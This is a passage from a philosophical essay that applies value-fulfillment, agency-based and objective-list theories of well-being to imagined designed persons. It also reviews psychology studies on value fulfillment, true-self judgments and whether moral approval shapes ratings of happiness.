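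The theory now supports a stronger conclusion about anorexia. Starvation weakens the woman's muscles and immune system, so she finds it harder to do her job, look after people she loves, dance, or keep up her friendships. If she still manages these things, she is partly lucky. Raibley concludes that valuing the opposite of health amounts to identifying with a desire to harm oneself. Fulfilling a value still adds something to her well-being, but her life is a poor one even if she sincerely approves of it.

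### Comparing a person with a flourishing agent

Raibley's second change is to stop adding up episodes. As Raibley explains in *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being*, such adding assumes atomism, the view that each basic good makes the same contribution to a life whatever surrounds it. For the hedonist Fred Feldman, one such good would be Jones's being happy to degree +12 at noon on a certain day. Holists think the surroundings can matter, so a success may be worth less in a life with inner conflict. Atomists reply that inner conflict matters only if it lowers the total, whereas holists think it makes a life worse even when the total stays the same.

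Raibley sides with the holists and compares the whole person with a model of a flourishing agent. By agency he means only the ability to deliberate, set ends and carry out complicated plans. He argues that choosing and realizing values is an exercise of agency, and that if this is why it matters for well-being, other aspects of good agency probably matter too. He admits that this doesn't strictly follow.

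The model agent realizes her values and is stably disposed to keep doing so. Her values are coherent and responsive to evidence. Anything that makes a person more like this agent is good for her, and anything that makes her less like this agent is bad for her. How long she lives also counts.

Lynn doesn't fit the model because her values don't respond to evidence. Avoiding women brings her at most relief, never joy, yet she doesn't reconsider. If she has no religious objection and mainly fears what her family and friends would think, she is also ignoring the many lesbians who live happily and the many people who would accept her. Raibley allows that the case would be more complicated if Lynn were religious.

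Claudia is harder to criticize on this theory. She too ignores evidence from her own feelings, but suppose she grew up poor, has craved money and standing ever since, and will go on craving them. She has learned to manage her bad moods, and she adjusts her plans quickly when the market changes. She would then be fairly close to the model, so the theory would imply that she is faring well, "even if not superlatively well", a conclusion Raibley finds unacceptable.

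Raibley therefore adds that the model agent has little conflict between her values and her drives and feelings, or among the drives and feelings themselves. He argues that nobody could act on values alone, since we also need drives such as hunger, which gets us to eat. He also cites a theory from cognitive science on which conscious values guide action partly by sending information to unconscious processes, which then do much to produce it. On this view, a person whose values conflict with the rest of her mind isn't functioning well as an agent, even if she gets a great deal done. The conflict therefore harms Claudia directly, despite her success. Raibley thinks her values should be changed to agree with her emotional nature, which is slightly different from Haybron's advice that she fulfill that nature.

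This verdict is plausible, but Raibley was already confident that Claudia isn't faring especially well, and he extended the model until it gave the same result. Philosophers often work this way, and there is nothing improper about it, but the model is then only as good as our judgments about the people we used to build it, all of whom were human. The model also assigns no weights to the different ways a person can depart from it, so the theory can't settle whether someone who fulfills her values brilliantly but has poor health is better off than someone healthy who fails at most things.

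### Cheerful servants and fragile minds

The revised theory gives grounds to criticize some designs that might meet the structural requirements. In *Happiness is not Well-Being*, Raibley (2011) describes Robert, a manager who becomes deeply depressed after losing his job late in his career. A doctor prescribes a new antidepressant, and within two weeks Robert is calm, sociable and always smiling. When creditors call about taking his house, he chuckles that he must be in trouble. When his sister tells him that their beloved older brother has died, he says it's too bad and asks if she wants to see a movie.

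Raibley thinks Robert is doing badly, because his emotions no longer help him protect what he cares about. He compares Robert to someone born unable to feel pain. The same reasoning applies to soma, the drug in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, if it produces an effortless calm that leaves people with no inclination to do anything. A designer might be pleased with a servant like Robert, who would stay friendly however badly anyone treated her, but he can't give her a good life just by making her content with whatever happens.

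Bea has no such defect. She is upset when someone dumps oil in the river, and she does something about it. If she is also healthy and her maker has given up his power to rewrite her, very little is wrong with her according to the revised theory.

Cal is more fragile, because losing the clock takes him from 14 to −14 on the additive formula. Losing the river takes Bea only from 12.6 to 6.9. Raibley gives no formula for dispositions, but we can get a rough idea of why they matter by averaging over what might happen. Suppose each of them has the same probability $q$ of losing the clock or the river. Then their averages are

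$$\text{Cal: } 14 - 28q \qquad \text{Bea: } 12.6 - 5.7q$$

Cal falls below Bea once $q$ exceeds about 0.06, and below Ana, whose average is $5.6 - 4.2q$, once $q$ exceeds about 0.35. On the revised theory, this risk counts against Cal even if nobody ever touches the clock.

His designer can address this worry in two ways. He can protect the clock, perhaps by getting the town to list it as a historic monument. Or he can make Cal adaptable, so that if the clock goes he soon becomes just as devoted to the bells. On Raibley's theory, this adaptability would be good for Cal. Raibley says that people who become disabled may fare very well if they adjust their values to suit the abilities they still have, and that people who age gracefully do something similar. But the more adaptable Cal is, the more useful he also is to an employer, who would like a worker who becomes devoted to whatever task comes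 next.

### Healthy for what kind of creature?

Cal still has only one value at a time, and Raibley's model agent has many. Thomas Hurka, for one, holds that a well-rounded life is better than an equally accomplished but specialized one. But Raibley asks, in reply to Haybron, whether a person with a simple nature and simple values couldn't fare well by living a simple life. He also says a theory should focus on a person's actual values regardless of their content. So he needs some other reason to require a range of values.

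His reason seems to be that human beings need it. Over a normal lifetime people lose interests and abilities, and someone with a rich and changing set of values can replace what she loses. Friends also support us and make us more resilient. All this is true of Ana, and if Cal's designer gave him a human temperament, it is probably true of Cal too, and he will get lonely. But suppose Cal never gets bored or lonely, his hands never stiffen, and nothing else about him requires company or variety. Then a second value wouldn't make him any more likely to succeed with the clock.

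Raibley's account of anorexia depends on human biology in the same way. Not eating harms the woman because her body needs food and because she needs strength to keep up her career and friendships. A being that got its energy from sunlight and cared only about staying thin could fulfill this value for a century without damaging itself. It wouldn't be ill, though we might find it odd.

One way to decide what health is for someone like Cal is to hold him to the human model, by which he falls short because he has too few values and no friends. But it is unclear why he should have to resemble a human being to be healthy, when a cat can be healthy without being able to read. Raibley restricts his theory to adult human persons and doubts that a single theory covers every being with a welfare, so Raibley could reasonably say that his theory doesn't apply to this version of Cal.

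Or we could call a mind healthy if it is well equipped to realize its own values. This fits Raibley's view that an emotional system functions properly if it serves the person's success as an agent. He also defends health as something that helps people achieve their values, whatever those are. By this standard, Cal is in excellent health. By choosing the clock as Cal's value, his designer also settled which strengths Cal needs and which weaknesses don't matter.

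The demand for healthy agency therefore excludes careless designs, such as minds that are brittle, permanently numb or deeply conflicted. Anyone who makes people should avoid these. But the demand does much less to exclude a well-made mind with a narrow or selfish purpose. It doesn't require good aims either, so a sturdy person who enjoyed cruelty could also meet it. Raibley thinks that wicked people can prosper, at least for a while, and that we should criticize them for treating others wrongly, not for faring badly.

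### Happiness in a worthwhile life

One might think the main problem with Cal and the grass counter is what they care about. In *Objectivity and Subjectivity in Theories of Well-being*, Badhwar defines well-being as happiness in an objectively worthwhile life. On her account, such a life requires autonomy and reality-orientation. Autonomy is the disposition to think for oneself about important matters, and reality-orientation is the disposition to seek the truth about them and live accordingly.

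Badhwar argues that well-being has to be something we have reason to care about, for ourselves and for others. Tiberius and Alicia Hall claim that when we wish someone a life that lives up to her appropriate values, we wish her something worthwhile. But a value can be rotten even if it suits a person's emotions and survives new information. Someone might care most about getting special favors from the government or keeping certain groups out of good jobs. Badhwar says the rest of us have reason to hope this person doesn't live up to his values, and no reason to spend our resources helping him.

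A subjectivist can agree with all of that. We may hope that a bigot fails because his success, though good for him, would be terrible for other people. Successful bigots gall us partly because they seem to be doing so well. So our unwillingness to help a man doesn't show that our help wouldn't benefit him. Badhwar's argument is more persuasive about the grass counter. Her counting harms nobody, so if we hesitate to wish her life on a child we love, our reason isn't moral.

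Badhwar avoids the usual complaint that objective theories alienate people from their own good. On her view, a person's values give him well-being only if they are good and he takes some joy in them and approves of them. So she would not say that writing for a newspaper is good for Samia, who gets nothing out of it.

This asymmetry creates a different problem for someone whose designer made her unable to enjoy anything worthwhile. The grass counter finds music, travel and company dull, so they can't give her well-being. Counting can't either, because it isn't worthwhile. If nothing available to her can make her life go well, it is hard to see what she would lose if a developer paved the lawn. Badhwar could reply that the grass counter would lose her happiness, which a good life needs. But Badhwar's definition describes the highest good for a person, so it doesn't settle how much a lesser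 life is worth to the grass counter.

The charge of elitism is that objective theories reserve well-being for clever or cultured people. Badhwar replies that her theory requires no special achievement, and that everyone capable of well-being can be autonomous and reality-oriented. People have these abilities to different degrees, but they also differ in how cheerful they are by nature, and nobody concludes from this that happiness isn't part of well-being. This is a fair answer for most adults, but it is less reassuring about a designed mind too simple to think about important matters. It seems to imply that such a mind can't have well-being at all, which would allow a manufacturer of simple servants to claim that they have no well-being to harm.

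Sumner asks who should decide which lives are worthwhile. Badhwar answers that if there are objective standards, anyone who knows them can apply them, and that she can do so without telling people their lives are worthless. She also thinks her theory gives paternalists little encouragement, because forcing good values on someone would do no good. Those values benefit a person only if she finds them attractive enough to make them part of how she thinks and feels.

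However, this obstacle protects only people who already exist. A designer doesn't have to force his favorite values on anyone, since he can create someone who finds them attractive from the start. If he accepts Badhwar's theory, he even has a reason to do so. The result may be very good if he is right about what is worthwhile, but if he is wrong, the person he creates will share his mistake and need all her reality-orientation to discover it.

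Bea does well on Badhwar's theory. She thinks for herself, knows where she came from, and cares about poems, friends and a river. The theory doesn't distinguish her from Ana, because autonomy in Badhwar's sense is a trait that Bea has now.

### Where does the list come from?

Badhwar's two traits don't settle which pursuits are worthwhile. *The Desirability of the Good* (2025) defends an objective list theory and offers a test for what belongs on the list. Something is an objective good if most people want it most of the time, most people who get it enjoy it even if they hadn't wanted it, and the satisfaction lasts. People who have overlooked its benefit must also be able to come to appreciate it, and they must miss it badly when they lose it. Health and freedom, which most people hardly notice until they lose them, pass easily.

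On this account, people's desires are evidence that these things are good, but don't make them good. Their desirability rests on basic features of human nature. This makes the list less arbitrary and keeps the goods close to what people can care about, which helps with alienation. But it brings back the difficulty about health. Suppose a company makes a million people like Cal, who all want accurate clocks, take lasting satisfaction in them, and are heartbroken when one stops. If the test is what most of these people want and enjoy, accurate clocks are an objective good for their kind, and the company has in effect decided what is on the list. If the test is only about human beings, it may not apply to them.

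### Joy that fits its object

Rossi and Tappolet, in *Well-Being as Fitting Happiness*, try to find a standard of worth inside happiness itself. Their argument has four steps.

1. Happiness is a broadly positive balance of emotions, moods and sensory pleasures.
2. Each of these states presents the world as good or bad in some way. Fear of a dog, for example, presents the dog as fearsome.
3. Such a state fits if the world really is as it presents it. Fear fits a dog that is attacking you but not a harmless puppy.
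4. So happiness can also fit or fail to fit, and well-being consists in happiness that fits.

Rossi and Tappolet hold that happiness aims at the good, so it is natural to think that a person's life goes well when her happiness achieves its aim. This explains why happiness might need a qualification at all, whereas requiring it to be authentic or deserved before it benefits anyone seems like adding a condition to get the right answers. The grass counter's joy presents her counting as worth rejoicing in. If it isn't, her happiness fails by its own standard. They say the same about someone who enjoys torture and someone in the experience machine.

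The theory also avoids the usual form of alienation, because nothing can benefit a person unless it contributes to her happiness. It gives more weight to feelings that reflect what she values. Claudia has little happiness of any kind, so the theory implies that she is badly off.

Cal's happiness is probably partly fitting. An accurate clock is useful, and a little satisfaction in keeping it right is appropriate. But he responds to the clock as other people respond to their children. Rossi and Tappolet say that a feeling fits only partially if it is stronger than its object deserves, and admit that such cases make a person's overall well-being hard to estimate.

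A subjectivist can agree that being fitting, or accurate, is a merit in a feeling and still ask why it makes happiness better *for* the person who feels it. Fear can be accurate too, and its accuracy doesn't make it pleasant or make the frightened person's life go well. Our reluctance to enter the experience machine is some reason to think that accuracy matters to well-being, but the grass counter isn't deceived as someone in the machine would be. She is right about the number of blades, and she knows that nobody else cares.

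She could also ask why her joy doesn't fit. On Rossi and Tappolet's account, the pleasure of morning coffee fits if the taste really is pleasurable. Presumably that depends partly on the taster, because what is delicious to a dog may be disgusting to us. If what is worth enjoying can vary with the creature, perhaps counting really is delightful for someone with her temperament, and her designer made her happiness fit by choosing that temperament. If it doesn't vary, the worry about elitism is most serious, because someone has to explain why human feelings are a good guide to what deserves joy and hers are not.

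Rossi and Tappolet imagine someone whom perverse conditioning has caused to love music, which really is good. They are willing to say that her happiness is inauthentic but still enough for well-being. On their view, Bea's happiness is therefore as good for her as Ana's is for Ana.

A more troubling case is possible. Suppose a hospital owner who wants to save on wages creates a nurse who loves nursing above everything and would happily work every night of the year. Her patients recover, and their recovery merits her joy. She may also think for herself, look honestly at her life, and conclude that nursing is a fine way to spend it. She seems to meet both Rossi and Tappolet's requirement and Badhwar's. Requiring worthwhile aims excludes the groundskeeper's design because grass is trivial, but it doesn't exclude a design made for selfish reasons that happens to give someone a good aim.

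### Four kinds of theory

The table below compares how Ana, Bea, Cal and Claudia fare on four kinds of theory. The structural theory is value fulfillment with no historical condition, and the historical theory adds one. The agency-based theory is Raibley's revised one, and the objective-worth theory combines Badhwar's view with Rossi and Tappolet's. We assume that Bea and Cal are in good health and that nobody can rewrite them. Only the historical theory might treat Bea differently from Ana because Bea was designed, and its defenders disagree about her case.

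| Person | Structural | Historical | Agency-based | Objective-worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Her life goes well. | Her life goes well, since she grew into her values. | Her life goes well, despite some ordinary conflicts. | Her life goes well. |
| Bea | Her life goes better than Ana's. | Disputed. She had no earlier values for anyone to override, but she also lacks a past of her own. | Her life goes at least about as well as Ana's. | Her life goes well. |
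| Cal | His life goes best of all. | Disputed, for the same reasons as Bea's. | His life goes less well if we hold him to the human model, and very well if we judge him by his own purpose. | His life goes moderately well at best, because a clock deserves only so much joy. |
| Claudia | Her life goes fairly well if only fulfillment counts, and less well if her values must suit her feelings. | It depends on whether her parents implanted her values. | Her life goes less well than her success suggests, because her values conflict with her feelings. | Her life goes badly, because she isn't happy. |

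## What do experiments show about fulfilled values and the true self?

Ana, Bea, Cal and Claudia are imaginary, so verdicts about them depend on argument and intuition. Psychologists have evidence about real people that can test some of those arguments and intuitions. They have asked people how far they live by their values and how they feel, and have studied when people regard a value as part of someone's "true self", the deepest and most authentic part of that person.

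### Which human values conflict

Many psychologists sort values into ten broad types, using a scheme by Shalom Schwartz. *Values and Subjective Well-Being* (Schwartz and Sortheix, 2018) arranges the types in a circle, with compatible types next to each other and conflicting types on opposite sides. Concern for other people's welfare conflicts with pursuing one's own success and power. Independence and novelty conflict with security, conformity and tradition. Research in more than 80 countries largely fits this pattern.

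Several of the cases discussed so far also fit this pattern. Bob's career and family pull him toward opposite sides of the circle, at least if he works for success. Joe's church stands for tradition, and the relationship he wants would defy it. Ana's values fit together better because they belong to three neighboring types. Translation is creative and independent work, cleaning the river protects nature, and honesty serves her friends. A designer who wanted to give a human being harmonious values could choose them from neighboring types.

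Schwartz traces the ten types of values to people's biological needs, the demands of cooperation, and what groups need to survive. A designer who built a mind without those needs might not have to arrange its values in Schwartz's circle.

How much people care about each type of value has little to do with how satisfied they are with their lives. Schwartz and Sortheix report survey data from 121,495 people in 35 countries, in which no type's importance had a correlation with life satisfaction stronger than 0.11. A correlation of that size accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in life satisfaction. Value-fulfillment theorists would expect roughly this, since on their theory well-being requires fulfilling values as well as having them.

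### A nine-day diary study

In *Value fulfillment and well-being*, Hanel, Tunç and colleagues (2023) asked whether fulfilling one's values leads to well-being or the other way around. They recruited 184 people from Europe, India and Türkiye, averaging 27 years old. Every evening, participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they had acted on five of Schwartz's value types: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement and conformity. The researchers also combined daily ratings of mood, satisfaction, motivation and sleep into a score for positive well-being, and ratings of stress, anxiety and depression into a score for negative well-being. With 1,434 daily responses, they could test whether one day's answers predicted the next day's.

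They did, in both directions. The coefficients below are the ones that met the researchers' threshold for significance, p < 0.01.

| One day's score | Next day's score | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on self-direction | Positive well-being | 0.11 |
| Acting on conformity | Positive well-being | 0.06 |
| Acting on hedonism | Positive well-being | 0.05 |
| Acting on hedonism | Negative well-being | −0.06 |
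| Positive well-being | Acting on achievement | 0.17 |
| Positive well-being | Acting on stimulation | 0.12 |

In their abstract, Hanel and colleagues also claim that positive well-being predicts self-direction and that negative well-being predicts less achievement. Their results don't support either claim, since the p values are 0.087 and 0.268.

All these effects are small. If someone went from not acting on self-direction at all to acting on it as much as possible, a coefficient of 0.11 would predict an improvement of about one point out of ten the next day. Diary studies also can't rule out a common cause, such as a good week at work. Still, the influence plausibly runs both ways. DeYoung and Tiberius had already argued that people who are doing well are better able to fulfill their values.

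Hanel and colleagues expected people to benefit more from fulfilling a value if they cared about it more, but they found no significant difference. This result is awkward for the theory because the additive formula makes the benefit proportional to the value's importance. The study may have been too small to detect a difference. Or an evening of relaxation may cheer up nearly everybody, including people who don't think pleasure is important. In that case, the diaries are better evidence about pleasant activities than about fulfilled values.

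A value-fulfillment theorist needn't give up the formula because of this, since the formula is about well-being and the researchers measured satisfaction and mood. For the same reason, she can't count the study's positive results as direct support for her theory. A hedonist could accept all the data and say that fulfilling our values is good for us because it makes us feel better.

The participants also reported only whether they *felt* they had acted on their values, which the theory distinguishes from fulfilling them. Most people seem to draw a similar distinction. According to the blog post *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* (2009), the philosopher Daniel Haybron told people about a man who thinks his life is going well when it is actually a catastrophe. They said the man was happy but lacked well-being.

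Unlike Bea, all the study's participants had acquired their values in the usual ways, so we can't learn from their diaries whether fulfilling a designed value does a person less good.

### Which changes reveal the true self?

The other evidence concerns how we judge people like Bea. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people are more likely to see someone's true self in behavior they consider morally good. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the three studies with 803 Americans. The originals had 130 and 201 participants.

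In the first study, participants read about people who had changed for the better, for the worse, or in morally neutral ways, such as coming to prefer cats to dogs. They said whether each change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" learned from society or other people, or from neither. On average, they attributed 2.72 of the four good changes to the true self, but only 2.14 of the four bad ones and 1.46 of the neutral ones. In an alcoholism item, about 65 percent of participants attributed the change to the true self when it was for the better, compared with about 35 percent when it was for the worse.

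The effect was large but smaller than in the original study. Whether the change was good, bad or neutral accounted for about 20 percent of the relevant variation in answers, compared with 39 percent in the original. But participants were more likely to see the true self in a boss who changed for the worse than in one who changed for the better, and the direction of the change made no clear difference for a romantic partner.

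The second study tested whether judgments about a person's true self depend on the observer's own approval of the change. Four changes went in a liberal direction, such as from sexism to egalitarianism, and four in a conservative direction, such as from atheism to religion. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how far each change was the person's true self emerging.

| Participants | Liberal changes | Conservative changes |
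|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Both groups read the same stories, and each thought that the people who had moved toward its own views had become more truly themselves. This effect accounted for about 35 percent of the relevant variation, compared with 4 percent in the original 2014 study.

People tend to call a change of values authentic when they approve of the result. They are also slightly more likely to do so when the change fits social norms, with most correlations between 0.07 and 0.30. They could therefore be less likely to call the values of someone like Cal authentic, since his devotion to a clock is harmless but very odd.

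### What does Jim value?

Approval also affects judgments about what a person values. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) discusses an earlier experiment about Jim, who believes in racial equality but sometimes gives in to an urge to discriminate that he wishes he didn't have. People tend to say that Jim doesn't value discrimination, as Frankfurt, Watson and Raibley would all expect.

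Other participants read about a version of Jim who believes in advancing his own race but sometimes gives in to an urge to treat everyone equally, and wishes he didn't. They tended to say that this Jim does value equality, although he disowns the urge just as firmly. According to Newman and colleagues, people count an attitude as one of Jim's values if they think it belongs to his true self, and they assume that his true self is good.

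Raibley can reply that he is defining a technical notion of valuing, which doesn't have to follow ordinary usage. That seems fair, but then he can't appeal to what we would naturally say about someone's values without checking whether we approve of those values.

We should check in the case of Lynn, who disowns her attraction to women. Newman and colleagues describe a study in which some participants read about a man who desires other men but believes on reflection that homosexuality is wrong. Others read about a man who feels distaste for homosexuality but believes on reflection that it is acceptable. Liberals tended to say that the accepting belief was part of the man's true self and the disapproving belief wasn't. Conservatives tended to say the opposite.

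Most philosophers who discuss Lynn presumably think there is nothing wrong with loving women, so their own moral views may lead them to see her attraction, and not her disapproval, as the real Lynn. This worry applies less to Raibley's argument that the conflict harms her, because he accepts that the disapproval is really her value.

### Can bad people be happy?

If moral disapproval also distorts our judgments of how well people are doing, we should be wary of our reactions to the grass counter and the happy slave. In *True Happiness*, Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues tested whether it distorts judgments of happiness. They described people who feel good almost every day, rarely feel bad, and are highly satisfied with their lives. In one version, a nurse feels this way because she gives sick children vitamins, and in another because she poisons them.

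Participants who read about a good person agreed more strongly that she was happy than participants who read about a bad person did, averaging 6.34 and 5.44 on a scale from 1 to 7 (d = 0.66, a medium-sized effect). The difference remained when the same participants read both versions, and it also appeared among researchers who study happiness.

Phillips and colleagues argue that people don't rate bad people as less happy just because they are reluctant to say nice things about them. That reluctance should be strongest for the worst people, but participants rated a violent white supremacist as happier than a shallow liar. In another study, participants thought that good and bad people *felt* equally good, but still rated the good people as happier. Phillips and colleagues conclude that the ordinary concept of happiness is partly moral.

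Kneer and Haybron doubt this in *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness* (2023). They reanalyzed the answers of people who had read both versions and found that 67 percent rated the good and bad characters equally happy, so a minority produced the difference. Many in that minority explained that the bad person must be sick, addicted or secretly miserable.

Kneer and Haybron therefore ran an experiment in which 164 people rated the happiness of wrongdoers whose societies approved of what they did. One was a cheerful plantation owner in the early 1800s who pays little attention to the cruel treatment of his slaves, and participants compared him with an equally cheerful doctor. Moral goodness now made only a small difference to the ratings (d = 0.35). About four in five participants gave both men the same rating, and the wrongdoers' ratings still averaged close to 6 out of 7.

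I find Kneer and Haybron's interpretation more convincing, because it explains why the difference shrinks when the wrongdoer seems mentally healthy. If they are right, most people can disapprove of someone's life and still judge accurately how happy he is. People seem worse at keeping disapproval out of their judgments about which values are truly his.

People seem to think happiness requires something like coherence. In research published by the Cognitive Science Society, Americans saw inner harmony as necessary for happiness but didn't think that harmony required virtue. By that standard, both Bea and the grass counter could be very happy.

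### Should we trust our intuitions about designed values?

These experiments support an argument against relying on the intuition that designed values aren't a person's own.

1. When we say that someone's values aren't really her own, our judgment depends partly on whether we approve of them.
2. Whether we approve of a value has no bearing on whether it is hers.
3. So our judgment is partly a response to something irrelevant.
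4. Therefore, the intuition that designed values aren't a person's own is weak evidence that their origin matters.

This is a debunking argument, meant to weaken a belief by explaining why people would hold it even if it were false. It fits some of the best-known cases rather well. In Mele's harsher case, manipulators give an exceptionally kind woman a killer's values. The experiments suggest many people would deny that the killer is her true self even if nobody had manipulated her. If the manipulators had instead made a killer kind overnight, I suspect some people would say they had brought out the good in her.

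None of these experiments involved implanted values, but Newman and colleagues discuss a closely related finding. People blame someone less for a bad act if she was too overwhelmed by emotion to stop herself, but they don't praise her less for a good act done in the same state. If people treat manipulation the same way, they will cite it as an excuse for the killer but overlook it when it produces a kind woman.

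However, people's approval of a change doesn't fully explain whether they see it as authentic. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy, which is a respectable pursuit, but most people still feel that the dean's experts have made her values less her own. Disapproval made participants in Lee and Feldman's study less likely to call a change authentic, but they still attributed more than half of the bad changes to the true self.

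A defender of historical conditions can also say that a biased judgment may be correct. A juror may vote to convict a guilty man because she dislikes his tattoos. Her vote is weak evidence of his guilt, but his fingerprints on the safe are still good evidence. Similarly, Colburn's argument about covert influence doesn't depend on our disliking what the cinema advertises. The debunking argument weakens the historical theorist's appeal to intuition, but she can still offer arguments like Colburn's.

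Someone might also reject step 2 by arguing that people's true selves really are good, and that participants who favored good changes were recognizing this. Badhwar might be sympathetic, since she thinks only good values can give a person well-being. But this reply wouldn't help the historical theorist, because if goodness makes a value someone's own, a designer can meet the requirement by choosing good values.

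The debunking argument also applies to the opposite intuition, that Bea's values are her own. They may seem so because she cares about poetry, honesty and a clean river. If her maker had given her a sincere contempt for foreigners, we might be much quicker to say that the contempt was his rather than hers.

The fairest test keeps the values the same and changes only their origin. Someone might think that a bigot's contempt is his own if he grew into it, but not if he was designed to have it. Disapproval of the contempt can't explain that difference. The same test can be run with Ana and Bea, whose values most people like.

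Our opinion of the designer could still influence our judgment in this test. We can remove that influence by imagining someone with Bea's values who, like Mele's Athena, appears by magic without anyone having planned her. If her values seem to be her own and Bea's don't, we are probably reacting to Bea's maker. If neither woman's values seem to be her own, we are troubled by the women's lack of a past, not by Bea's having been designed.
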